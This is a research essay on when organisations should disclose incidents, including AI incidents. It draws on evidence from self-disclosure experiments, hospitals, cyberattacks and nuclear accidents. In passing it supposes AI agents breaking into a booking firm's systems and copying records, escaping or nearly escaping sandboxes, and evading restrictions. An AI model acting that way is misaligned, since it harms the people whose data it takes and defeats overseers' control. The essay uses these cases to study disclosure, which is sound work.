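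The secret began to leak before anyone announced it. In November, rumours spread online that AI companies had broken common forms of encryption. A social media post by an Anthropic researcher added to them, although he said he had not meant it as a hint (Wheatley, 2026, *Cryptography researchers form new group amid rising speculation*). After the NSA's warning, the software developer Filippo Valsorda studied which methods the agency wanted removed and inferred that the weakness probably lay in 256-bit elliptic curves, a kind of encryption that much of the web uses (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). By 7 December the New York Times had also identified elliptic-curve cryptography as an area of concern (Grubbs, 2026, *Un cri de cœur chiffré*).

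It is hard to see how the NSA could have given useful advice without letting readers guess roughly where the problem was, since people need to know which systems are weak to replace the right ones. The method of attack, however, seems to have stayed secret.

Withholding the name of the weak method also had a downside. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) describes a confusing week in which people speculated that banks were days away from being vulnerable. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) worries that frightened organisations will rush the change and break important systems. As he understands it, the experts who know the details have promised to keep quiet, so the people best placed to calm the public cannot explain what is going on.

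Soghoian raises another problem with relying on the NSA, which is that the agency breaks codes and so may prefer some weaknesses to stay open. Outsiders cannot tell whether it already knew about these particular weaknesses, and no public evidence shows that it did. A second adviser without that interest would help. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, 21 cryptographers who advise on how to disclose a break, could fill this role if the companies and the government let its members see the findings.

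### Whether to pause the research as well

The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei says it is unclear whether every company complied. The NSA pushed back on the reports on 8 December (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Grubbs writes that the agency denied wanting to slow progress and described its work with the companies as protection against foreign spies.

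The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure when people need time to repair a system in use (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). But she argues against slowing the research itself, because people come to trust encryption when it survives attacks, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She discloses in the article that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a stake in the field.

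Her argument is persuasive when applied to finding weaknesses. Two companies separately found some within months of each other, so a third could be close behind, and a pause in America would not stop it. The case for a pause rests more on theft. A spy could steal any new attack that a company develops, and according to VandeHei, some intelligence officials fear that China will. A short pause while a company tightens its security could therefore make sense even if a long one wouldn't.

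Restrictions can also hinder the repair. Grubbs reports that Anthropic introduced new limits on cryptography research with Claude on 8 December and acknowledged that they might block some legitimate work, including the design of new encryption. Anthropic expected the limits to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models, but the people affected could include many of those who design replacement encryption.

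### What made quiet handling defensible

| | Citicorp | Meltdown and Spectre | Northern Rock | AI encryption findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | Welding the joints | Software and processor updates | Emergency loan, with no full guarantee for savers at first | New encryption, which will take many organisations years |
| Planned end of secrecy | None | 9 January 2018 | 17 September 2007, then brought forward | None announced for the methods |
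| Outside authority informed | City officials and police | Not US-CERT | Bank of England, regulator and Treasury | US government |
| How the news came out | A journalist heard it at a party | Outsiders read public code | BBC report | Rumours, then an official warning |

Keeping a danger quiet worked best when the people doing it knew what was wrong and how to fix it. LeMessurier knew which joints needed steel plates, and Intel knew what its processors were doing. If no repair is under way, silence only delays people finding out, and they remain in danger until then.

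A danger is also easier to keep quiet when few people are needed to repair it. A vendor with one faulty program can keep a secret for a month without much trouble. Repairing Meltdown took so many programmers that their work gave the secret away, and the same will probably happen with encryption, which almost every organisation has to replace. Those in charge should have a public statement ready from the first day, in case the news gets out early.

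A fixed end date stops a temporary secret from becoming permanent. The people who repaired the Citicorp tower set no such date, and they stayed silent long after the danger had passed. An embargo can run past its deadline for good reasons, but someone then has to justify each extension.

Telling an outside authority is useful only if that authority is willing to disagree with the company. New York's building commissioner knew about the tower's defect and helped mislead the press. An authority is a better check if it has no stake in the secret and can publish over the company's objection.

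Silence is also much easier to defend when the people at risk could do nothing with the information, a condition the Citicorp planners ignored. Most computer owners could not have protected themselves from Meltdown before the patches existed, but people living beside the Citicorp tower could have left.

### How often an AI incident would qualify

Nobody has counted how many AI incidents meet these conditions, but almost none can meet them at first detection. On Monday morning, the engineer in the invented case doesn't know what needs repairing, so she can't judge whether a quiet repair would be enough.

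If the developer has identified the flaw in the download server by Wednesday and the software company is writing a patch, an embargo of a few weeks on the technical details would be reasonable. An embargo on the break-in at the booking firm would still not be justified, because the firm can change its passwords as soon as it is told.

The argument for secrecy during repair does not fit stolen model weights well, because the developer has no repair to wait for and so no natural date to end the secrecy. It may still have good reason to keep quiet for a few days while the police trace the thief. The argument is also hard to apply to a model that has learned to get around its restrictions, because its developer may be unable to tell whether a correction has worked.

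The case for secrecy is stronger when testers find that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, because publishing the model's answers could do great harm and the developer can keep the model unreleased while it works on safeguards. But another company's model may reach the same ability within months, so the developer would need to warn the government and its competitors about the capability while keeping the dangerous details secret.

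## Experiments on organisations that report their own failures

A company that expects its bad news to come out may announce it first, hoping to suffer less. Researchers call this self-disclosure, or "stealing thunder", an idea they took from trial lawyers. In 1993 Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle asked volunteers to act as jurors in mock trials. They were less likely to convict a defendant when the defence revealed the damaging evidence first than when the prosecution did.

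In a 2005 experiment, Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen found that people thought an organisation more credible when it broke the news of its own crisis than when someone else did. Readers also saw the crisis as less severe, according to *Why practitioners do (not) apply crisis communication theory in practice* (Claeys and Opgenhaffen, 2016). Researchers in several countries have since found similar benefits, and Coombs, in *Crisis Communication as Course Correction*, calls the effect very robust.

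This may give an AI developer a selfish reason to be open, although the results of later experiments conflict on which organisations benefit. Nearly all of those experiments measure what people think of the organisation, not whether a warning kept anyone safe.

### Headaches, a chemical spill and rejected insurance claims

Fennis and Stroebe (2013), in *Softening the Blow*, ran three experiments with Dutch students. In the first, 65 students read a newspaper story about an invented drug company whose cholesterol pill could cause headaches. Some read that the company had called a press conference to announce the side effect, and the rest read that an outside agency had discovered and exposed it. All could then fill in a coupon for a free CD-ROM from the company containing a health check. Of the 34 students who read about the press conference, 20 did so (59%), compared with 4 of the 31 who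 read about the outside agency (13%).

This evidence is unusual because it records what people did rather than their opinions. The difference is also very large for such a small change to a story. But with so few students, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 26 to 66 percentage points, and ordering a free disc is a much smaller commitment than staying with a supplier after a security breach.

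The two stories also differed in more than who disclosed the side effect. The first let readers assume that the company had found the side effect itself, so they may have been rewarding it for checking its own drug. A developer that learns of a break-in from the victim and then rushes out a statement might not get the same credit.

In the second experiment, 71 students read that a real maker of paints and chemicals had spilled waste into the Rhine. Fennis and Stroebe varied whether the company or an environmental group reported the spill, and whether older headlines on the page made the company seem successful or troubled. On a trust scale from 1 to 5, the troubled company scored 2.83 if it had reported the spill itself and 2.31 if the environmental group had. The successful company scored 2.77 and 2.78, so reporting the spill itself made no difference.

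A third experiment, in which 74 students read about an insurer that had rejected valid claims, produced the same pattern. Fennis and Stroebe suggest that a good reputation protects a company from the suspicion that it was hiding something, while candour from a disreputable company surprises people. The disreputable insurer was still trusted less than the reputable one.

If this holds for AI developers, a well-regarded developer has little to gain in reputation by disclosing an incident before others do, so the companies one would hope to see set an example have only a weak reputational incentive to do so.

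### Which organisations benefit, and from what kind of bad news

In 2016, Claeys and Opgenhaffen described the research as unanimously in favour of self-disclosure. Two 2018 studies from the University of Twente made it less clear when self-disclosure works.

In *Should the shady steal thunder?*, Beldad, van Laar and Hegner (2018) gave 273 Dutch participants one of eight versions of a story about an organisation that had either sold a harmful product or done something immoral. The versions also differed in who broke the news and whether the organisation had a good reputation. When the organisation broke the news itself, participants trusted it more and were more willing to buy from it if it had a good reputation.

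This result is compatible with what Fennis and Stroebe found, though the two may seem opposed. A well-regarded company can be more trusted than a disreputable one after confessing and still gain nothing compared with letting someone else break the news. Coombs cites the Twente study as a sign that even organisations with very bad reputations benefit from speaking first.

Experiments disagree about whether speaking first helps a company when its product has caused harm. Beldad and colleagues found that it worked better than waiting. *An experimental study into the effects of self-disclosure and crisis type* (Hegner, Beldad and Hulzink, 2018) tested 180 Dutch participants and found no advantage. Self-disclosure preserved their trust only when the company had behaved immorally.

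The small samples may be part of the reason. If the researchers divided participants evenly, each version of the story had about 34 readers in the first study and 45 in the second. Groups of that size are large enough to detect a large difference between two messages, but too small to show reliably that the difference is bigger in one kind of crisis than another. A developer would be unwise to rely on either result. An AI incident may also be both kinds of crisis at once, for example if a model breaks out of its sandbox after a manager has switched off the monitoring to save money.

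*How to tell the crisis* (2025) studies what happens when a company admits that it has broken the law, a situation closer to a developer reporting itself to a regulator. The effect of self-disclosure depended on the company's record of social responsibility. It seemed to work through how serious people thought the violation was and how angry they felt, both of which were linked to their view of the company's ethics and their willingness to invest in it.

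Lee (2016), in *Weathering the crisis*, found that self-disclosure helped only when participants were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. Participants who felt attached to the brand also judged its disclosure more favourably. AI developers may therefore get less credit for disclosure than an ordinary manufacturer would, since some critics already accuse them of publicising incidents for gain.

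*How to maximize the effectiveness of stealing thunder in crisis communication* (Kim and Lee, 2021) describes two studies in South Korea. In the first, 286 people gave written answers. Some distrusted all corporations and saw a company's confession as another selfish tactic. The second was an experiment with 426 people that varied who broke the news, how transparent the company was, and whether it followed up well. When the company broke the news itself, people judged it more ethical and said they would speak more favourably of it to others. But the gain in credibility depended on good follow-up, so a developer that discloses an incident early and then does little about it may not earn much trust.

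In *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, Zhou and Shin compared what organisations said and the emotions the public expressed in six paired cases from Western and non-Western countries. They concluded that self-disclosure may not work the same way in every culture. Their evidence is weak because nobody assigned the organisations at random to confess or wait, and those that confessed may have done less harm or had better managers. Still, the caution is reasonable for companies whose products people use worldwide, because much of the other evidence comes from Dutch and Canadian students.

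### Confessing before the facts are known

At first sight, the experiments suggest that a preliminary notice, with so much still unknown, would earn its sender very little trust.

Nguyen, Guyer and Fabrigar (2021), in *Stealing thunder*, compared detailed confessions with vaguer ones in four studies and found that detailed ones worked best. Vague and moderately detailed confessions gave weak protection, and their combined studies showed no sign that either improved people's overall opinion of the person confessing. A vague admission may look evasive, and it leaves people wondering about what they have not heard.

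Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, looked for something that people with few facts could offer instead of facts. In their main experiment, they gave 201 Canadian students a story about Brian Wallace, a fictional politician who campaigned against corruption. His team had accepted money from a prohibited donor and returned it. Either an oversight committee or Brian himself revealed this, depending on which version of the story the students received.

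In some of his statements, Brian also said he was coming forward because he did not want to break the public's trust and thought dishonesty was unjust. In others, he said he had found the problem through an extensive investigation with his team. A final version included both explanations. These additions gave no substantial new facts about the donation. The students then rated him from 1 to 9.

| What the students read | Trustworthiness | Expertise | Credibility |
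|---|---|---|---|
| A committee revealed the donation | 3.76 | 4.66 | 4.34 |
| Brian revealed it | 4.75 | 5.40 | 4.90 |
| Brian revealed it and said why | 5.63 | 6.24 | 5.75 |
| Brian revealed it and said how he had found it | 5.73 | 6.08 | 5.66 |
| Brian revealed it and said both | 5.58 | 6.08 | 5.69 |

Adding either explanation to the confession raised trust by nearly as much again as the confession alone had, and giving both worked no better than giving one. The researchers had also run five similar experiments, some of them about a doctor who had not cared for a patient properly after surgery. Not all of these showed a clear benefit individually, so the team pooled the data from all six experiments, which covered 1,573 students. In the pooled data, the explanations still raised trust, but they raised credibility only slightly and no longer affected perceived expertise.

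The size of the benefit is less certain than the paper suggests. It gives the same effect size for confessing and for adding an explanation, a correlation of 0.13, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation in people's ratings. From this it concludes that an explanation roughly doubles the benefit to trust. But the second correlation seems too high. The test statistics are 6.97 for confessing and 3.61 for explaining, and in the paper's other pooled comparisons the effect size rises in proportion to the test statistic. On that pattern, the correlation for explaining should be about 0.07, so an explanation probably adds about half as much trust as the confession does.

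Even half would be useful to a developer on the morning it first detects an incident. The engineer in the invented case doesn't know what the model copied, but she knows how she found the login and why the company is calling. The notice to the booking firm could add, "One of our engineers found this today while reading the logs of a weekend test. We are telling you before we finish investigating because your passwords may be at risk." Both sentences would stay true even if the investigation later found something worse.

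The experiments do not quite test that notice, however. Brian could say exactly what his team had done and that it had returned the money, but the developer cannot say whether anyone has lost anything. He could also say that the matter had been investigated extensively, while the developer has barely begun its investigation. An honest explanation can also be unflattering. The CDC's account of its stuck steriliser door was honest but hardly reassuring, and Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues expect no benefit from admitting that the discovery was a fluke or that an employee had threatened to go public.

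### Why communication staff wait anyway

Claeys and Opgenhaffen interviewed 25 Belgian communication professionals with crisis experience. All 25 accepted the value of self-disclosure in theory, but many preferred to wait in practice. Their most common approach was to solve the crisis internally and hope the public never heard about it. One consultant recommended drafting a statement, watching the press, and using the statement only if the story got out, by which time an organisation has usually lost the chance to disclose the crisis first.

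They were reluctant partly because they feared saying something they would later have to correct, the same worry that delayed the CDC's warning to its staff. Some also had trouble persuading managers, who hoped the problem would never come to light or thought their company was a special case. About half of the outside consultants said they often clashed with clients' lawyers, who worried that an early admission would count against the company in court.

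None of the experiments described here tests the fear that a correction will damage trust, because in all of them the organisation's first account stays true. *Crisis leadership*, a comparison of more than 30 crises, recommends that the chief executive step forward when an organisation has to revise an earlier statement, but it does not establish how much trust the organisation loses by doing so.

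The wording of the first statement probably matters more. A developer that says "No patient records were copied" could be proved wrong within a day, while one that says it does not know yet only has to give an update later.

### Why speaking first might help

Researchers have proposed several explanations for the benefit, and they have different implications for AI incidents.

One possible explanation is credibility. People expect a company to say whatever serves its interests, so they tend to believe it when it says something that damages those interests. Fennis and Stroebe found some support for this in their insurance experiment. When they controlled for how trustworthy students thought the insurer was, the extra benefit a disreputable company got from speaking first shrank from 0.20 to 0.16 on their measure. Trust therefore seems to explain part of the benefit, but students may have called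 the insurer trustworthy because they already felt better about it.

If credibility is the main explanation, a confession should help the speaker more when they could have kept quiet. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Krylova, Longacre and Phillips in which people found a job applicant's confession more credible when the wrongdoing was unlikely to have been discovered otherwise. By the same logic, a developer that discloses an incident the night before a newspaper reports it will get less credit than one that discloses when nobody is asking.

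Another explanation is that a confession makes the news less valuable. People tend to value information more when it is hard to get, so a secret that a journalist uncovers seems more important than the same facts in a press release. One of the Belgian consultants, a former journalist, said that reporters lose interest in a sensational angle when they no longer have an exclusive. Claeys and Opgenhaffen also cite research in which self-disclosure reduced media and consumer attention to a crisis.

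The remaining explanation is that a company that speaks first can frame the event by choosing the words, the tone and the day. The Belgian professionals gave this as their main reason for acting early. Readers may also assume that a company would hide only something serious, so the problem looks worse when others expose it. Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen found that readers saw a self-disclosed crisis as less severe, but Lee found no difference.

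For an AI incident, the credibility explanation is the most welcome, because a developer that people believe can also warn them effectively. If self-disclosure instead works by making people lose interest, or by making a break-in sound minor, it may help the developer by making people less likely to act on the news.

### How much the experiments can support

Most of these studies randomly assigned people to read different stories, so a difference between large enough groups almost certainly comes from the stories. Real cases don't allow this comparison. The tennis player Maria Sharapova announced her own failed drug test in 2016, lost several major sponsors and received widespread public support. Nobody can say how she would have fared if the tennis authorities had announced it first.

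But the stories in these experiments are much simpler than an AI incident. Typically, a student reads one page about a stranger or a company and answers questions a few minutes later. After a real incident, victims may appear on television, rivals may publish different accounts, and the company may revise its figures repeatedly. Most of the companies in the experiments also sold ordinary products or services, whose risks people roughly understand. Someone who does not know what a sandbox is may struggle to judge whether an AI's escape from one is trivial or alarming, and might react quite differently from the students when the developer discloses it.

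The published effects may also be too large, because small studies tend to produce striking results by chance and journals are more likely to print those. When Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues pooled in the experiments that had not worked well, several of their benefits shrank or vanished. Nobody appears to have done the same for the whole literature on self-disclosure. *Effects of attributed responsibility and response strategies on organizational reputation* (Ma and Zhan, 2016) comes closest, but this meta-analysis covers what organisations say in response to a crisis, such as an apology or a denial, rather than who breaks the news.

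A more basic limitation is that the researchers only compare how an organisation fares when it confesses with how it fares when someone else exposes it. A company deciding whether to speak also considers the possibility that nobody will ever find out.

Students rated Brian's trustworthiness at 4.75 when he confessed, 5.63 when he also explained why he was confessing, and 3.76 when the committee exposed him. Suppose students who had never heard about the donation would have given him 6, a number invented for this example. Confessing without an explanation would then give him a better average rating than staying silent only if the chance of exposure were above 56%. With the explanation, the threshold drops to 17%. If the explanation adds only half as much to his rating as the confession does, as the pooled results suggest, the threshold is about a third.

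The experiments suggest that a good explanation reduces the harm to reputation from admitting a failure, but a politician who cared only about his reputation would still keep quiet about a donation that nobody was likely to find. The experiments therefore do not show that a manager who expects a secret to stay hidden would be better off disclosing it. The economic models support a similar conclusion about a self-interested developer.

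### Protecting a reputation and protecting people

Trust in a developer has some value to the public, because people who distrust every statement a company makes may ignore its next warning. But an announcement can protect a company's reputation without helping the victims. A well-worded statement that an agent "accessed a third-party system" might score well in an experiment even if the booking firm never learned that the system was its own.

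Coombs recommends that an organisation's first response to any crisis should tell people how to protect themselves and help them cope with what has happened. It might tell people to stay indoors after a chemical leak, or to stop using a product after a recall. After an AI break-in, the equivalent would be telling the booking firm which passwords to change and which logs to save.

The same chapter shows how the two aims can conflict. Coombs says a common goal of crisis communication is to shorten the time people pay attention to a crisis, because an organisation's reputation and share price can recover once the coverage stops. That is sensible if the danger has passed, but if thousands of dental patients still need to watch for fraud, the developer should want coverage to continue until they have heard about it.

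Denial can produce a similar conflict. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues suggest that when an accusation is weak, denying it may serve the accused better than confessing, at least until stronger evidence appears. Suppose a technician at the booking firm suspects the developer but has only part of a network address. A denial might protect the developer's reputation for a few weeks, but it would also send the technician to look elsewhere for the intruder while the stolen passwords still worked.

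Compensation raises the same problem. Coombs reports experiments in which apologies and compensation did little for a company's reputation when people were morally outraged, as they may be when managers knowingly did wrong. A company that cared only about its image might then decide not to pay, even though its victims' losses are the same whether or not the public is outraged.

A company has even less reason to publicise a near miss. One of the Belgian managers asked why anyone would tell the whole world about a faulty product that had not yet reached the shops. That seems reasonable as advice on reputation, but other AI developers could still benefit from a private warning about an agent that almost left its sandbox. These experiments concern news that reaches the public, so they offer little guidance on private warnings.

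An experiment on whether warnings protect people would need to measure what people do after receiving one. Researchers could run a drill with several hundred volunteer firms, sending some a short notice within hours and others a full account two weeks later. They could then count how many firms changed their passwords and how quickly. They could also send some firms a correction, and later a second warning, to find out whether an early mistake makes people slower to act the next time.

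## Lawsuits, share prices and public alarm after disclosure

People who argue for silence usually worry that others will sue, sell shares or leave town, none of which the volunteers in those experiments could do. There are records of how often these reactions occurred after hospitals admitted errors to patients, after listed companies announced cyberattacks, and when officials in Pennsylvania and Japan had to decide how much to say about a damaged nuclear plant.

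### A hospital system that admitted its errors

Before 2001 the University of Michigan Health System usually passed malpractice claims to its defence lawyers. In July of that year it began to admit fault and offer compensation whenever its own investigation found a medical error. If it found no error, it explained why and, when necessary, fought the claim. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compared claims from before the programme with later ones.

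| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims a month, per 100,000 hospital stays and visits | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits a month, per 100,000 hospital stays and visits | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to settle a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Average cost of a lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |
| Claims paid each year | 53.2 | 31.7 |

The "after" period starts in February 2003, when the programme was fully running, for the first two rows and in July 2001 for the others. Total liability costs fell by 59% relative to the health system's revenue. The fall in claims is more striking because the total included requests for compensation that began with the hospital's own disclosure. But the researchers could not separate these from the claims that patients started, or work out how many lawsuits the disclosures had prompted.

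The study compares one health system with its own past, so it cannot isolate the effect of disclosure. If a hospital's lawsuits fall from 100 a year to 60 while those at similar hospitals fall from 100 to 70, disclosure may account for 10 of the 40 fewer lawsuits. If the similar hospitals fall to 50, disclosure may have caused 10 extra lawsuits. Michigan had capped some malpractice damages in 1994 and made patients give six months' notice before suing, and reported claims fell across the state from 2000 to 2007.

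Some evidence suggests that the programme did more than follow the trend. The health system's claims rate was flat from 1995 to 2001 and began to fall only when the programme started. Its actuaries had expected the rate to stay flat, and it fell to more than 25% below their forecast. Still, the hospital changed several things at once. It used its investigations to make care safer, which may have prevented injuries, and it refused to settle weak claims. Richard Boothman, who ran the programme, also co-wrote the study.

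People at Michigan's hospital also kept reporting incidents after it became more open with outsiders, despite the fear that such openness makes staff hide their mistakes. Staff and others reported 2,660 incidents to the hospital's risk managers in the 2001 financial year and 15,650 in 2008. The programme may not have caused the increase, because the number had started rising earlier, from 360 in 1998.

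### Why some researchers expected more lawsuits

In *Disclosure of medical injury to patients*, Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2007) modelled the effect of disclosure on litigation. They expected disclosure to increase lawsuits rather than reduce them, and thought the main question was by how much.

Their pessimism is understandable, because most patients whom a hospital injures through negligence never sue, and some never learn that anyone made a mistake. If a hospital negligently injures 100 patients and ten would normally sue, disclosure might dissuade five of them from suing. But if one in ten of the other 90 sues after hearing the truth, that adds nine lawsuits, and the total rises from 10 to 14.

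An AI developer's lawyers could make the same calculation. Telling the booking firm about the login creates a possible plaintiff.

Michigan offered money as well as disclosure, so its results do not refute the forecast. Pennsylvania has required hospitals since 2002 to tell patients about serious errors, but does not require them to offer money. *Breaking the Silence*, a paper on nurses in Saudi Arabia, summarises the Pennsylvania research. It reports that claims per 1,000 admissions did not change, but that hospitals paid much more to settle claims over disclosed errors than over undisclosed ones. This may be partly because the disclosed errors involved worse injuries.

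### Results from other hospitals

Six Massachusetts hospitals tried a programme like Michigan's. Of 989 cases of harm that researchers reviewed there from 2013 to 2015, only 5% led to malpractice claims or lawsuits, according to Stanford Health Policy's *In patient injury cases, revealing facts & offering apology does not lead to increase in lawsuits*. When the programme led to compensation, the median payment was $75,000, compared with about $225,000 for patients nationwide who won malpractice lawsuits. This comparison makes the programme look better than it should, because people with severe injuries are more likely to go through with a lawsuit.

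Kachalia, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals’ Malpractice Claims And Costs*, compared Massachusetts hospitals that had adopted the programme with similar hospitals that had not, which the Michigan study could not do. Claims and legal costs improved at some of the hospitals that adopted it, and liability did not worsen at any of them.

Even this result is disputed. In *Reassessing the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program* (2023), LeCraw, Montanera and Mroz allege three serious statistical flaws. In *Reply to LeCraw, Montanera, and Mroz on Hospitals’ Malpractice Claims and Costs* (2023), Yitshak-Sade, Kachalia and colleagues answer that their critics' preferred method does not suit the question and gives inaccurate results. In *A Rejoinder on the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program* (2023), the critics welcome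 the original team's statement that it had not intended a causal analysis. They also complain that an agreement over the data prevents outsiders from checking the results.

LeCraw does not oppose disclosure. She worked on a study of Erlanger, a five-hospital system in Tennessee, where legal claims fell by 66% after a similar programme began in 2009, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals cut liability costs when staff apologizes for medical errors, study finds*, though this was another before-and-after study. When staff explained an error to patients and their families, an apology alone resolved 43% of the cases. Michigan's hospital employed its doctors, but Erlanger's doctors buy their own insurance, so the approach may also work where doctors are not hospital employees.

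Hospitals in New York managed the disclosure but struggled with apologies and compensation. One reason, according to AHRQ, the US government's healthcare quality research agency, was a worry that New York law lets patients use an apology as evidence in court.

There is fairly good evidence from hospitals that admitting errors and offering to pay for them does not lead to ruinous lawsuits. The evidence that openness reduces lawsuits is much weaker, and there is little evidence about admitting fault without paying. Hospitals also have an easier task than AI developers, because they know who the patient is, can examine the injury, and admit fault only after an investigation. After the break-in at the booking firm, thousands of dental patients might each have a small and uncertain loss, and the developer would have to contact the firm before knowing whether there were any losses.

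### Share prices after cyberattacks

Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, studied 276 attacks on American listed companies between 2010 and 2015. They classed an attack as withheld if the company had known about it for at least two days when someone else, such as a customer or the hackers, revealed it. They could apply this test because companies often admit later when they first knew. Companies had disclosed 143 of the attacks and withheld 47. Outsiders revealed the other 86, which the companies dismissed as unimportant or ignored.

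In the 30 trading days after the news, shares in companies that had disclosed their attacks fell by 0.72% relative to the market, too little to distinguish from no change. Shares in companies that had withheld attacks fell by 3.56%, and by 4.83% if the company had kept quiet for more than two weeks before outsiders found out. Companies that waited two weeks or more but then announced the attack themselves did no worse than those that announced sooner.

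Companies chose which attacks to hide and tended to hide the worse ones, so the fivefold difference in losses between hidden and disclosed attacks does not show that hiding an attack makes the loss bigger. Among the few companies that estimated the damage, hidden attacks cost 1.81% of the company's market value on average, compared with 0.62% for disclosed attacks. These averages come from only 13 and 19 cases, respectively.

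Amir and colleagues tried to separate the effect of hiding an attack from the effect of the damage it did. Some states require companies to report breaches to the state attorney general. The researchers assumed that incorporation in such a state makes a company more likely to disclose an attack without making the attack any worse. Using only this difference between companies, they found no sign that withholding news of an attack in itself lowered the share price.

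This test is weak. Companies withheld 11.8% of attacks in the strict states and 19.0% elsewhere, a small gap based on only 51 attacks in the strict states. Breach laws also generally depend on where customers live, not where the company is incorporated. One version of the result, taken literally, implies that hiding an attack raises the share price by 20 percentage points, so the method cannot have measured the effect with any precision.

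If hiding an attack really carries no extra penalty, the study's results give a selfish manager no reason to disclose it. Announcing a severe attack would cost shareholders about 3.6% for certain, while hiding it would cost them the same amount only if someone found out. The data don't include companies that hid attacks and were never caught.

The researchers also estimated how suspicious investors must be before managers disclose. They used Dye's model, in which investors cannot tell whether a silent company has any news. If losses are spread evenly, the worst attack that companies are willing to disclose costs twice the average for disclosed attacks, or 1.44%. Silence costs a company the average hidden loss of 3.56%, multiplied by the chance that investors think it is hiding something. The two costs are equal when that chance is about 40% (1.44 ÷ 3.56), so a manager does better by keeping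 quiet when the chance is lower. The estimate is rough, and using the companies' own damage figures instead of share prices raises it to 69%. But in an ordinary week, investors in an AI developer would be unlikely to think there was a 40% chance that it was hiding a sandbox escape.

Executives' stockholdings also seem to affect disclosure. Companies whose top executives held more stock relative to their salaries withheld 33% of their attacks, compared with 23% at other companies. In later work, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading when companies withheld attacks, and less where state law clearly required a report.

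*Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) suggests that companies mostly stay silent about cyberattacks because disclosure almost automatically leads to lawsuits. An AI developer's lawyers may therefore find cyberattacks a more realistic precedent than hospitals.

Since 2023, US rules have required listed companies to report any cyber incident that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) examined 54 such filings and found that shares fell by an average of 3.07% between the day before the filing and five trading days after it. Shares in companies worth less than $2 billion fell by an average of 7.49%, while those in larger companies rose by 0.43%. Block did not adjust for movements in the wider market, and the filings came from only 36 companies.

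A frontier developer is closer in size to the larger companies, so it may have little to fear from its shareholders. The small software company whose download server had the flaw could suffer much more from the same announcement, which is a reason to warn it before naming it publicly.

### How rarely people panic

Enrico Quarantelli, an American sociologist, spent half a century studying how people behave in disasters. His *Conventional Beliefs and Counterintuitive Realities* (2008) reviews six popular beliefs about people in disasters: that they panic, loot, wait passively for help, suffer severe mental illness, abandon their duties and cannot rise to the challenge. Field researchers in the early 1950s found little or no support for these beliefs, and Quarantelli argues that the decades of research since then have shown them to be wrong.

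Some of the disagreement is about what "panic" means. Quarantelli (2001) points out in *The Sociology of Panic* that people use the word widely in everyday speech and in several professions. A newspaper may use it for shoppers buying bottled water or for savers queuing outside Northern Rock, who had good financial reasons to queue. Sociologists usually mean something narrower, such as people fleeing without regard for others. Quarantelli's research suggested that this happens mainly when people believe that their escape route is closing and that nobody will help them. Someone who reads that a stranger may have copied her dental records is not in that situation.

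In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) argue that officials may fear that the public will panic, may cause a panic, or may panic themselves. They draw on their research into the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, though they call their argument "evocative, not definitive". Many police officers, event stewards and members of the public also believe in mass panic.

Officials who fear panic may delay a warning, leave out the worst possibility, or offer reassurance they cannot justify, even when panic is unlikely. But much disaster research concerns fires, floods and earthquakes, where people can usually see the danger. They cannot see a stolen password or a copied file, just as they cannot see radiation, so nuclear accidents may be a better guide to how people would react to an AI incident.

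### Three Mile Island, 1979

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, lost cooling water and part of its core melted. That morning the state's lieutenant governor, relying on information from the plant's owner, told reporters that everything was under control. That afternoon he told them the situation was more complex than the company had led the state to believe.

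Two days later, officials at the federal nuclear regulator misunderstood a radiation reading and recommended an evacuation. The governor first asked everyone within ten miles to stay indoors, then advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. The advice to leave covered about 3,500 people, but a survey for the regulator found that about 144,000 people living within 15 miles of the plant left home.

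This evacuation is the best evidence here to support officials who worry about overreaction. About forty people left for every one the governor had advised to go. They lost wages and paid for travel to avoid what turned out to be a very small release of radiation.

Most people who left drove their own cars, often to stay with relatives or friends, and came back within days, so the evacuation was not panic in the sociologists' sense. In the survey, most of those who had left said the situation seemed dangerous, and most also said the information was confusing. A parent who had heard "under control" on Wednesday and "stay indoors" on Friday had some reason to doubt that five miles was the right distance. Nobody knows how many would have left if the company and the authorities had given one consistent account from the start.

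The regulator's mistake shows that a mistaken early warning can do harm. That doesn't mean officials should have waited, because the core had melted and they did not yet know how badly. They could have said what the reading was, who had taken it and where, which might have exposed the misunderstanding sooner.

An AI developer could cause a similar overreaction with a vague public statement. If it announced only that an agent had "entered outside systems", thousands of companies might shut down services the agent had never touched. Calling the booking firm privately would avoid most of these shutdowns, provided the developer was sure there were no other victims.

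### Fukushima, 2011

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami cut off the power that cooled the reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three of them melted down. The government had a computer system, SPEEDI, for forecasting where radioactive material would drift, but did not publish any of its forecasts until 23 March. In the meantime, thousands of people from the town of Namie took shelter in Tsushima, a district to the north-west that became one of the most contaminated places outside the plant. Goshi Hosono, an adviser to the prime minister, said in May that officials had withheld forecasts because they feared a panic.

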